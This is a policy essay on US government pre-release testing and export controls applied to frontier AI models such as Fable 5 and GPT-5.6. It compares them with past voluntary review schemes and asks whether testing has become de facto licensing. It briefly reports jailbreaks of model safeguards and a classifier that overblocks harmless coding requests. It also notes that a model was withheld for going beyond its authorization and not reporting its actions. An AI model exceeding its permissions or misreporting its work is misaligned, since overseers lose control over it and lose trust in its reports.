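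The version with fewer safeguards thus came back first, which makes sense if officials cared mainly about who could use the model. The annex listed known organisations, while anyone with an account could use Fable 5. The reported flaw was in the safeguards that made this open access acceptable.

Anthropic meanwhile trained a classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier stops that technique in over 99% of cases, but this figure isn't an estimate of how often the safeguards would stop a new technique. With the classifier added, the safeguards also block harmless coding and debugging requests more often, and Fable 5 passes those requests to the less capable Opus 4.8.

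On 30 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). DW reported that Anthropic had first agreed to look for and address security risks and to cooperate with the government. The controls had lasted 18 days, and Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. In Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick describes two weeks of work with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Anthropic also referred to the government's "approval" of Mythos 5 on 26 June.

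Anthropic also promised government partners earlier access to future models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards. It said it would assign technical staff to work with the testers and provide computing power for government testing and research. Some of this extends work that began nearly two years earlier. But Lutnick's letter of 26 June refers to a commitment on standards and releases, so Anthropic made at least some of its commitments while it still needed his consent to restore Fable 5.

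Anthropic didn't need a licence or a test to release the models on 9 June. From the evening of 12 June, it risked criminal penalties if it served foreigners without a licence, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick decided when that requirement ended. For foreign users this was an explicit licensing requirement, assuming the statute supports it. American users lost access for a practical reason, but they also had to wait for Lutnick's decision. Because the government acted after the launch, the episode was closer to a product recall than to ordinary preclearance.

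Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts", but that this action had not met that standard.

### GPT-5.6

With GPT-5.6, officials acted before the launch. OpenAI had been previewing the model to the government for about a month, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had met White House officials in early June. On 25 June, news emerged that two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, had asked OpenAI to limit the rollout while the administration built its testing framework. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

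OpenAI had expected that it might need to stagger the launch, but not on such strict terms. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that the government had to approve each of the around 20 partners in the first group. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 rollout now requires US government approval* reports that Altman told employees in a memo that officials would approve access "on a customer by customer basis" during the preview. Lutnick, who had halted Fable 5 earlier that month, had also called Altman, even though OpenAI had already shared its plans for a limited release with senior officials.

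The preview began on 26 June, the day Lutnick partly restored Mythos 5. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said that it was limiting the first group at the government's request and that this should not become the "long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, foreign partners and cyber defenders. OpenAI has a commercial interest in wide release, but its point about defenders is sound, because most organisations with software to repair were not among the 20. OpenAI accepted the terms as the best route to broader availability within weeks.

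Besides the government's request, OpenAI gave the limits of its own testing as one reason for a phased release, since benchmarks cannot capture every way people might use a model. It had found that GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model in the series, did not reach "Critical", the cyber level in its risk framework that calls for the most caution. Sol identified bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI might well have staged the launch even if the government had not asked, though probably without officials approving each customer.

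OpenAI was legally free to release GPT-5.6 without the government's consent, and Fortune (2026) notes that the company described its own case as voluntary, in contrast to Anthropic's. But Fable 5 was still offline when OpenAI agreed to the limits, so the company had a recent example of what the Commerce Department could do to a model. Asked at the July hearing whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

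OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began and close to the "couple of weeks" Altman had hoped for. OpenAI said that officials supported its plan for a wider launch, barring any concerns in the additional testing period. It is unclear from the dates whether a concern could have stopped the launch, which would mean OpenAI needed de facto permission, or whether OpenAI would have launched anyway and was only giving notice under pressure. The preview more clearly required permission, because a customer could not join until an official agreed.

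### Releases since August

Outsiders have less information about later models because the government now tests them under an unpublished framework. In August, the NSA's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). Outsiders therefore rely mostly on what the developer chooses to disclose about a particular launch.

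OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is the most useful comparison with the June cases. OpenAI released it on 17 November to several groups of ChatGPT subscribers and to developers through its API (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*). OpenAI found that the model meets its Critical threshold for cybersecurity, as quoted in thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Astra still went to a much wider group on its first day than GPT-5.6 Sol, which had to start with about 20 partners even though it fell below that threshold.

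A high cyber rating therefore did not by itself limit a model's initial release to a small group in November. Officials may still have been involved in the release, because a developer that had already completed a 30-day government review could launch in the same way. OpenAI had applied what it called its strongest safeguards yet, but it also reported that both GPT-6.2 models had become easier to jailbreak in some respects and that it had adjusted their refusals in response. If officials had treated any known weakness in a model's safeguards as grounds for a halt, GPT-6.2 would have been an obvious candidate.

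UK AISI's results on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra appeared on 1 December, after both models were released. The publication date doesn't show when the institute tested them, and The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* notes that the institute often gets access to models before launch. Either way, a British test would not show what American officials did.

OpenAI itself set some of the tightest limits on model releases since August. In late September it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It also limited GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra trained for authorised security research, to a small group of vetted customers. International Business Times'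 *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* reports that requests to the model must come from approved networks by default, and that OpenAI planned to extend access to all approved customers in its programme for such work. These limits resemble those officials requested for GPT-5.6, so a small first group does not by itself indicate government pressure.

GPT-6 Astra is harder to classify. OpenAI began a phased rollout on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*). The phasing alone does not show whether officials had tested the model first or asked for a phased release, since a developer can have its own reasons to start small.

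It is also uncertain whether the US government tested Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon before release, and whether any testing changed their release dates or terms. Anthropic's June pledge would cover its two models if they materially advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and Google DeepMind's agreement with CAISI provides for testing before release. The pledge and the agreement make such testing plausible, but neither is evidence that it happened or that officials asked for any change.

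## What earlier voluntary government reviews became

Critics of the June order fear that a voluntary review will turn into a requirement. The US government has reviewed private work on security or safety grounds many times, and five of those review programmes are old enough to show how they turned out. They show which features mattered, although they are not a fair sample, because people are more likely to remember programmes that lasted than ones that lapsed.

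### Cryptography papers

NSA had little competition in cryptography until academics began publishing on it in the 1970s. In 1977 an NSA employee, writing as a private member, warned the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers that a planned symposium could expose speakers to prosecution under arms-export law. *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the institute went ahead and the government took no action. In 1978 the Patent Office ordered George Davida, a Wisconsin computer scientist, to keep his encryption device secret or risk a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. It withdrew the order that June, after protests.

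NSA then sought an agreement, and at its request the American Council on Education formed the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included NSA's general counsel. The group considered compulsory review but rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and could not judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it proposed a trial of voluntary review instead. Authors would send a manuscript to NSA when they submitted it to a journal, and NSA would return it promptly and explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could take the dispute to a five-member committee. NSA's director would choose two of the members and the president's science adviser would choose three. The author could still publish regardless of the committee's advice.

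Davida, a member of the group, dissented, warning that a voluntary system could be the first step towards a compulsory one. By the time Wallerstein wrote, NSA had handled about 46 papers and found security problems in two, which it settled to everyone's satisfaction. About 15 years on, the system had not become compulsory. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) reports that the procedure was still in effect, that NSA had asked for only a few changes, and that there had apparently been no lasting chilling effect on academic research.

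Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, gives a bleaker account. He says that the researchers the scheme was meant for had "all but officially ignored" it, quoting a 1982 book on NSA, and that the agency had threatened to enforce restrictive laws in response. His account is hard to reconcile with 46 papers in a field that published fewer than 100 a year. But a few cooperative institutions may have supplied many of the 46, since the Massachusetts Institute of Technology already sent NSA all its cryptography research. Wallerstein does not say how many authors did not take part.

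NSA would have liked something stronger, because it worried that a "blockbuster" paper might slip through while it and the journal were reviewing at the same time. But it had no power it could safely use against an author who refused, because Justice Department lawyers had concluded in a nonbinding memorandum in May 1978 that using the arms-export rules to restrain the publication of privately developed cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. The rules still frightened people in other fields. Pierce notes that in August 1982 three departments used them to force more than 100 unclassified papers out of an optical engineering symposium in San Diego.

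Researchers who took public money had less freedom to publish. In December 1980 the National Science Foundation approved a grant to the cryptographer Leonard Adleman on the condition that he report any results that might need classification and delay publishing them for up to sixty days during a review. MIT objected to the wording and negotiated a different clause before its researcher Ronald Rivest took a grant. The government could make a waiting period a condition of its grants, even though it had failed to impose one on publication itself.

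### The Orange Book

In 1981 the Defense Department set up a centre at NSA to evaluate the security of commercial computer systems. Its criteria, published in August 1983 and known as the Orange Book, sorted products into classes from D (minimal protection) through C1, C2, B1, B2 and B3 to A1 (a formally verified design). A C2 system let owners control who could open their files and kept records for auditing. From B1 upwards, systems also had to stop users from passing classified data to people without clearance. A vendor could submit a product for evaluation by a team of experts. The agency then added it to its list of evaluated products, according to the National Computer Security Center's *The Rainbow Books*.

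Vendors had helped shape the criteria and thought they understood them, but *The Birth and Death of the Orange Book* (Lipner, 2015) describes how the evaluations soon surprised them. A 1982 draft had named real products as examples for each class, including IBM's RACF as a candidate for C2. The final version had no examples, and in 1984 RACF got only C1, apparently because it did not guarantee that a new file would be free of data from deleted ones. Lipner thinks IBM could have predicted that result from the text, but later surprises were harder to foresee. The book required little documentation at C2 and B1, yet evaluators began to demand detailed design documents, and vendors hired contractors to write documents that their own engineers did not use. A March 1988 entry on a forum shared by evaluators and vendors defined "security relevant" as "anything which the evaluation community feels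 may be relevant to system security".

Evaluation was also slow. The National Research Council's *Criteria to Evaluate Computer and Network Security* (1991) calls it "very time consuming" and points out that it delayed products because it had to follow implementation. The council preferred an independent review of the design, followed by evaluation of systems already in use. That would have got products to market sooner but given the earliest customers less assurance.

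Federal buying rules then made the ratings matter to vendors. In December 1985 the Defense Department reissued the book as a military standard, which made it a requirement for defence systems, according to the National Research Council's *The Orange Book* (1991). On 15 July 1987 a federal committee, NTISSC, issued a similar policy for the rest of the executive branch. Its *National Policy on Controlled Access Protection* (1987) set a minimum level of protection for executive agencies and their contractors, but only encouraged private companies to follow it. Agencies that handled national-security information had to use C2 systems, under the slogan "C2 by '92". According to Lipner, government customers then found it hard in practice to buy a commercial operating system that had not been through a C2 evaluation. Nobody had ordered vendors to submit their products, but those without a rating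 risked losing federal customers.

Lipner's annual counts, grouped here into periods, suggest how much difference this made. They include repeat evaluations of new versions.

| Period | Completed evaluations | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–87 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 1988–92 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 1993–95 | 33 | 11.0 |
| 1996–98 | 13 | 4.3 |

Most of the growth came after the 1992 deadline, so if the policy caused it, the effect was slow. The policy also did little for the more secure classes that NSA cared about most. Few customers wanted systems in those classes, and Digital Equipment cancelled its own high-security system in 1990 for lack of a market. By the late 1990s, vulnerability researchers were showing that evaluated products resisted attack no better than others. In 2014 the American successor to the programme concluded that broad evaluations of operating systems were not worth their cost.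 Lipner, who reviewed the Orange Book before its publication and later worked at Microsoft, thinks the programme did more harm than good.

### Encryption exports

Export control of encryption was compulsory from the start and became lighter. In the mid-1990s most products with keys longer than 40 bits were on the Munitions List, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell them abroad, and NSA advised on the decision. In a 1992 letter to a Houston reporter, reproduced in *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, 1992), NSA said it approved over 90% of the cryptologic products the State Department referred to it. That figure leaves out products that companies weakened before applying or never tried to export, so it is a poor measure of how much the licence requirement burdened companies.

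In late 1996 the president moved export controls on commercial encryption to the Commerce Department, whose rules now distinguish between products. For the more sensitive ones, the company files a classification request online with a technical questionnaire, as BIS's *Encryption review (CCATS)* explains. Under BIS's *Encryption commodities, software, and technology (ENC)*, last updated in February 2025, the company may export after 30 days unless the bureau has said by then that the product is ineligible. Exports to a list of favoured countries can mostly begin as soon as the company files. A coordinator at Fort Meade, where NSA has its headquarters, reviews the requests.

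The wait can last longer than 30 days, because BIS may put a request on "hold without action" to get more information, or for any other reason it considers necessary for an accurate classification, and days on hold don't count. During a hold, the company has to wait for an official to act, much as it would under a licence. BIS can also ask for technical details after the 30 days have ended, and suspend the exporter's eligibility if it doesn't receive them within 14 days.

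Exporters benefit most from usually being able to tell beforehand which rule applies. Network equipment, for example, falls into a stricter category if its keys exceed 80 bits and it carries at least 250 megabits of encrypted traffic a second. Patches and new releases do not need another review if the encryption stays the same. Public categories also made it easy to relax the rules for some products and keep them for others. In 2010 BIS replaced the 30-day wait for less sensitive products and most mass-market ones with registration and a yearly report in which companies classify their own products (Federal Register, *Encryption Export Controls*, 2010). Foreign competition probably contributed to this change. Congress had recommended as early as 1969 that licensing take account of whether buyers could get the same goods elsewhere, and strong encryption had since become easy to find.

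Software for penetrating networks is one category that still needs the 30-day request. Even after 30 days, the exception does not cover sales of these tools to government customers outside the favoured countries, so an exporter generally needs a licence for those sales.

### Foreign investment

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of agencies led by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for risks to national security. President Ford created it in 1975. In 1988 Congress let the president block a purchase, or order the buyer to sell the business afterwards, but did not require anyone to notify the committee. A buyer that filed faced a 30-day review and perhaps a 45-day investigation, and was normally safe from later action if the committee cleared the deal. A buyer could also skip filing and close at once, but might have to give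 up the business years later.

Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, took that risk. In 2012 it bought wind-farm projects near a naval training area in Oregon and notified CFIUS only afterwards. President Obama ordered it to sell them. Two years later a federal appeals court held that the government should have shown Ralls the unclassified evidence and let it respond. The ruling helped later companies contest a decision but did not limit the president's power to make one.

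Presidents used that power to formally stop or reverse only five deals between 1988 and mid-2018, though other buyers abandoned theirs when they learned of the committee's objections. Filings still grew, from 65 in 2009 to 237 in 2017. Some of the growth reflects a recovering economy and more Chinese investment, but lawyers also advised clients with sensitive deals to file voluntarily because clearance gave them certainty.

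The *Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act* of August 2018 made filing compulsory for certain deals in which a foreign government had a substantial interest, and it let the committee add deals involving critical technologies. The committee began that November with a pilot programme for 27 industries. Since October 2020 the duty to file on a technology deal has depended mainly on whether the buyer would need an export licence to receive the technology. The parties must file at least 30 days before closing, and they can face a penalty as large as the value of the deal if they do not. The act requires them to give notice but not to get consent, so they may lawfully close after the 30 days unless the committee suspends the deal or the president blocks it. Few buyers, however, would want to close with a review still open.

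### Crash-test ratings

American carmakers do not need official approval before they sell a new model. Under a 1966 law, each manufacturer certifies that its cars meet federal safety standards. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can test cars already on the market and order a recall of any that do not meet the standards.

The same agency set up a separate programme in 1978 to compare cars for buyers. It bought cars from dealers, crashed them into a barrier at 35 miles an hour and published the results. The legal standard at the time used 30 miles an hour, so the comparison test involved about 36% more energy. Stars replaced the technical scores in 1993, and a 2005 law required manufacturers to print them on the window stickers of new cars from September 2007. A carmaker may still sell a car with a poor rating or no rating, as long as the sticker is accurate.

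The rating therefore remained informational, but part of the test became law. In 2000 the agency adopted a rule raising the speed of the compulsory frontal test with belted dummies to 35 miles an hour, phased in from September 2007. By then, carmakers had almost 30 years of experience with the faster test. The agency made the change through public rulemaking and did not start treating low ratings as violations.

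### How the five compare with AI testing

| Programme | At first | Later | What decided the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography papers | Voluntary review | Still advice in 1996 | NSA had no power it could safely use against authors who refused |
| Orange Book | Voluntary rating | In practice, a condition of sale to many agencies | The government was a customer and told agencies what to buy |
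| Encryption exports | Licence | Fixed wait for some products, self-classification for others | Public categories, and release if officials did not object |
| Foreign investment | Voluntary notice | Legal duty to file for some deals | The president could undo a deal, and Congress added a duty to report |
| Crash tests | Published rating | Published rating, compulsory on the sticker | A separate law set the minimum, and the agency could buy the cars |

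When a programme became stricter in law, officials or Congress made the change through a new public rule. Practical pressure could arrive much earlier. Investors had reason to file with CFIUS for decades before anyone was required to, because the president could order a completed deal undone if it hadn't been reviewed. Congress added a duty to file 30 years after its 1988 law, whereas a federal buying policy followed the Orange Book after only four years.

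The cryptography review most resembles the June order in its formal terms. NSA ran it, participation was voluntary, and it covered work that was not yet public. Both fields were also small, with a few dozen cryptographers then and a handful of leading developers now. But under the study group's system, authors had an appeals committee, which the June order lacks. Their papers also had strong free-speech protection, and it is less certain how far that protection would cover selling access to a model. Since the Fable 5 order, developers have also known, as most cryptographers did not, that refusing to participate could harm them.

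NSA's computer ratings show the risk of letting evaluators interpret vague criteria as they go. But vendors wanted high ratings because they helped sales, whereas a high cyber score may lead to restrictions on an AI developer. A federal purchasing rule for AI would therefore have to reward developers for taking the test rather than for scoring well on it, and it would have little influence on developers that did not want federal customers.

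The encryption export rule and the June order both set a 30-day period. An exporter gains legal authority to ship when the rule's period ends, while the order's period only limits the government's early access. Encryption is also easier to classify than a model's hacking ability, because a key length stays the same from one patch to the next.

CFIUS review is the closest match for the risk of refusing. If a developer launches without the government's agreement, or a buyer closes a deal without filing, officials may act against it afterwards on evidence that it cannot fully see. The buyer is better off in two ways. It knows where the risk comes from, because Congress clearly gave the president the power to block its deal, and clearance normally protects it from later action. Anthropic had no such protection for Fable 5, although the government had helped test the model's safeguards.

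Crash testing differs from the American scheme mainly in that the agency doesn't need a carmaker's cooperation. CAISI does something similar when it downloads an open Chinese model and publishes a score, but it can test a closed model before release only if the developer provides access. Cars must also meet minimum safety standards set by law, separate from the ratings. No federal law sets a minimum for a model's cyber safeguards, so officials worried by a test result must rely on persuasion or on a power that Congress created for another purpose.

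## Whether voluntary testing hardens into permission

Even without licensing power, officials who worry about a model can delay its release if the developer expects trouble for refusing. A voluntary test could also become harder to refuse if officials have no set standard for approving a model, if the government rewards developers who take part, if courts and buyers come to expect the test, or if Congress writes it into law. So far there is good evidence of threats and some evidence of officials deciding without a set standard, but the case for the other routes rests mostly on forecasts.

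### Bargaining under threat

The bargaining starts when an official asks a developer for something no law requires, such as a smaller launch. The developer knows that the government can restrict its exports or investigate it, so it weighs the cost of complying against the cost and likelihood of punishment. It then complies, and the government never has to use its power. Even a small chance of punishment can be enough. If a two-week wait would cost Alder, the hypothetical developer, $50 million and an order restricting its exports would cost it $1 billion, waiting is cheaper whenever Alder puts the chance of an order above 5%.

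Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has described this threat openly. He is also a vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a White House AI task force formed in October, and handles its relations with developers. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reports that he agreed in an interview that month that export controls were an appropriate way to do so. He added that the executive branch had many other tools, including enforcement by the Justice Department. He said Anthropic refused to pull back a jailbroken model in June and was under export controls within two hours.

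Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Congress a different explanation from Michael's. He said the June order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. If Michael is right that the order followed a refusal, other developers would have reason to fear refusing other government requests. But Michael does not work for the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and he had his own quarrel with Anthropic. He had pushed to label the company a supply-chain risk, according to SBS's *백악관 SIF 공동의장 "정부 비협조 AI 기업 제어할 것"*, a Korean report on the interview.

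The government could use this kind of leverage for more than security. The James Madison Institute points out that when the government can keep a finished model from earning revenue, an administration can extract concessions, which may begin as safety measures and end as limits on speech.

Defenders of the programme can reply that Michael was talking about emergencies. He promised urgent action "should there ever be a real issue", which is different from punishing a developer for skipping a test. The task force's warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", quoted by Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, also came with an instruction to report incidents. Kessler's remark in July is harder to defend this way, because he linked the bureau's tools to companies that did not follow the path in the June order. The threat is also limited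 because, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, export controls work only at particular chokepoints once a model's weights are public.

The best test would be for a developer to publicly decline the NSA's assessment and launch a strong closed model anyway. If it kept its contracts and exports for several months, the threat would look empty. An order or investigation within days would suggest the threat was real, unless officials could name a danger that would have justified the action even without the refusal.

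### Discretion without criteria

Dean Ball contributed to the administration's AI Action Plan as a White House staffer. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from late June, he argued that the June order had really set up involuntary licensing, and that nobody knew the requirements for getting a licence, including the officials in charge. Every time a developer asked to release a model as capable as Mythos to the public, he predicted, "the answer from the government will be 'no'". (The essay begins with a note that it does not represent OpenAI's views, so Ball apparently had some connection to a company with an interest in the question.)

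Ball does not spell out why officials would refuse, but without a written standard, refusing is safer for them. An official who approves a model that later helps in an attack will get the blame. Refusing hurts the developer and its customers, and few people will notice if it prevents an attack. With a written standard, the official could approve any model that met it and point to the standard if something went wrong.

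He doubted a good standard would come soon. None of the officials he knew had experience with frontier AI, and CAISI's staff had reportedly spent much of the period after Mythos under a stop-work order that barred them even from communicating with other agencies. He thought a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

Ball agrees with the administration that the risks are serious, but he thinks withholding permission by default does much more harm than delaying one launch. Companies are building data centres on the assumption that they can sell worldwide, and the investment makes little sense if only a hundred approved firms can use the best models. He also argues that developers learn how to design safeguards by watching many people use them. If so, a developer that waits for proof that its safeguards work before releasing a model may be unable to gather that proof.

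His prediction was too strong. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were both available to the public within two weeks of the essay, although the framework was not ready until August. Officials evidently also felt pressure to allow releases, since the president wanted American models to beat Chinese ones. The weaker claim, that officials were deciding case by case without clear rules, has held up better. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* called the same pattern a "shadow AI policy".

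Ball's view would be stronger if models with similar scores and safeguards waited very different lengths of time, or if waits ended after a call to the White House rather than after a repair. It would be weaker if developers knew in advance which result would end the wait, even if the public did not. Outsiders can't easily compare the waits because only a few frontier models are released each year and the scores are secret.

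### Rewards for taking part

A developer might also join because it expects to gain. Under the June order, a participating developer helps the government choose the trusted partners, so its favoured customers can get the model early. It also gains a reputation as a company the government trusts. Cautious customers may then see its rivals as risky, which gives those rivals a reason to join. Once nearly every developer takes part, any developer that stays out is conspicuous, even though nobody has threatened it.

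An article in Just Security argues that the leading companies, having staked billions on AI, want the government to protect them from anything that might weaken their position. Loose official discretion may suit them better than detailed legislation, as long as they are confident of their influence. The article compares the order to the administration's Compact for Higher Education, which offered universities privileged access to federal money in exchange for new obligations.

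Companies have welcomed the scheme. Blaze Media's hostile article *Is China so scary that we must hand over AI* (2026) notes that Google and OpenAI's Sam Altman expressed support for the order, and that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, praised its "voluntary and phased approach". But when the government asked for a limited release of GPT-5.6, Altman called it "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress. The prospect of rewards therefore seems to explain companies' support for the scheme better than it explains why one of them would hold back a finished model.

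Declining a reward also differs from suffering a penalty, because a developer can forgo the government's goodwill and still release its models. The difference shrinks when every rival accepts the reward. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes rewarding developers with protection from antitrust law, which they want so that they can cooperate against theft of their models. Developers that claim the protection would have to release open versions of their models regularly, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. A developer could refuse and sell its models as before, but it would lack a protection that its competitors had.

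Without published criteria for trusted partners, officials could also give out rewards for political reasons. The Center for American Progress imagines them giving the Republican National Committee, but not the Democratic National Committee, early access to a model before an election. Nothing suggests that this has happened. Contracts or legal protections that went only to participants, without a security reason, would be better evidence that the rewards had become pressure. If developers outside the scheme kept winning comparable contracts, the rewards would be only an inducement.

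### Smaller and open-source developers

Smaller companies worry that they will bear the scheme's costs without getting its advantages. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework, according to Stan.

The reported exclusion of open models could help or hurt the companies that make them. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, explains that companies trying to catch up would face fewer regulatory obstacles. But customers might prefer a closed model that looked "government-approved", and companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model. The effect probably depends on the customer. A bank with a large compliance department may care about a federal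 test, while a start-up that wants a cheap model to run on its own machines probably won't.

Reflection AI, an American developer of open models, has shown that a company can publish a model and bring in private testers. It used outside evaluators for its Beam model and reported in November that the model added "limited" risk in each of four categories, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rachel Appleton Brings Experience in AI Transparency to an Open-Model Developer* (2026). Customers may not give private testing the same weight as government testing.

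SBS reports that Michael said he would like American open models to grow as an alternative to Chinese ones, though he conceded that none had reached the frontier. That may help explain why the framework leaves them out, but he was not discussing the framework.

Ropes & Gray points out that giving a model to an American signals-intelligence agency may raise security concerns in a foreign developer's own country. A European company could then have to choose between looking untested in the United States and upsetting its own government.

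### A standard that courts and buyers expect

Suppose that most leading developers take the NSA's test but one developer, Alder, does not. Criminals use Alder's model to shut down a hospital, and the hospital sues Alder. Its lawyers argue that a careful developer would have taken the test, and they point to the rivals that did. If the argument works, insurers may ask other developers for evidence of testing before insuring them, and government buyers may ask for it in their contracts. The test would still be voluntary, but few developers could skip it without risking their insurance or government contracts.

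American negligence law treats industry custom as evidence of reasonable care, but not as conclusive evidence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tug owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive the forecast, even though few tug operators supplied radios at the time. A court could therefore fault a developer for skipping a test even before the test was common. Wide participation in testing would make it easier for a plaintiff such as a hospital to prove negligence.

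Ropes & Gray predict that voluntary frameworks with broad participation will tend to "harden into de facto standards of care". The administration has since moved some way towards relying on existing liability law. The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI* reports that Kupor, another vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, said the force would focus less on assessing frontier capabilities than on standards from existing criminal and civil law. Legal experts warned that this would be hard, because legislators did not write product-liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

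A separate Justice Department task force will write guidance on prosecuting unlawful conduct that involves AI and on evaluating companies' compliance measures (The National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*). If that guidance gives credit for government testing, a developer that skips the test will be in a worse position when something goes wrong. The first court case may come from a state. California's attorney general sued OpenAI over its testing practices on 16 November, and the company called the suit unfair (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

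But a classified test makes an awkward legal standard. The hospital could not easily prove what the test would have found, and a developer that took it might not be able to show the jury its score. Even if courts adopted it as the standard, they would be requiring developers to test their models, not to get an official's approval. If a court treated ignoring the testers' advice as negligence in itself, however, that advice would have much of the force of an official decision.

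A judgment, insurance policy or federal contract that named the government's test would confirm the forecast. The forecast would look doubtful if judges and insurers accepted private testing like Reflection's instead.

### A later statute

To run voluntary tests, an agency acquires staff, software and working relationships with developers. If a serious incident then creates demand for a law, legislators in a hurry can make the existing test compulsory. Aria Austin and Daniel Barsky of the law firm Holland & Knight suggest in *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight* that the June framework may become the foundation for broader federal regulation. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) would welcome that, because she thinks the order created the basic structure of a workable regime but failed to make it mandatory (*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*).

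Some developers also want a law. Just Security reports that an OpenAI executive told Politico the company planned to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems. One can also oppose informal licensing and still want binding rules. Ball, for example, supports a federal law for frontier models that would override state rules, according to thezvi's *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing Prior To Frontier Model Releases*.

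The voluntary scheme could also delay legislation. Michael said in November that he wanted a framework to give Americans confidence in the companies, because otherwise "535 legislators" might write a law that could "kill the industry" (The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). By his account, the administration is using voluntary measures to prevent a statute.

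Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the November election, according to Wiblin in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*. They would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives to override a veto. Wiblin thinks that narrower measures such as mandatory incident reporting might get that much support, and that legislators could also use bills that Congress has to pass anyway.

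A new law might not adopt the NSA's test either. Nolan reports that Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bipartisan FRONTIER Act, has argued that oversight of AI "belongs in a civilian agency". In California, an expert panel recommended compulsory testing by independent auditors and state standards that refer to national and international ones (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). Such standards could give a federal benchmark legal force in California without action by Congress, but only if the federal government published the benchmark.

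The wording of a bill will show whether the existing test is becoming a requirement for government permission. A bill would confirm this if it named the NSA's threshold and barred release until officials approved it, but not if it required a test and still let the developer release after a fixed period, or if it gave the testing to independent auditors.

### Has it already happened?

After the government halted Fable 5, it was unclear whether officials had singled out Anthropic or would treat other developers the same way. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, thought the restrictions on GPT-5.6 showed that officials had not singled out Anthropic. Ball had reached the same conclusion a few days earlier.

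Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress makes the fullest case that developers need government permission. He argues that the administration, without a statute authorizing it, in effect sets the standards for frontier models, chooses who gets them early and decides when the public can have them. He cites the 8 July report that officials had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. He concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects to one president having sole control of the process, especially a president with a record of using federal power against opponents. The concession does not weaken his claim that permission is required, because a legitimate decision can still be a licensing decision.

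In October, more than three months after Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were released to the public, Conner still called the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system" in Lawfare. But in the same article, Conner treated the question of which models the framework covers as open. Unless we know who has to apply, it is hard to show that two decisions made in the same month amount to a licensing system.

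On the other side, the disclaimer in the June order carries little weight, because officials halted Fable 5 under a different law. Fable 5's return within three weeks shows that they did not want to keep it off the market, but licensing agencies also grant approvals, sometimes quickly. Defenders are right that the order sets no penalty for declining a test, but it is unclear how much reassurance that offers, since no developer is publicly known to have declined one.

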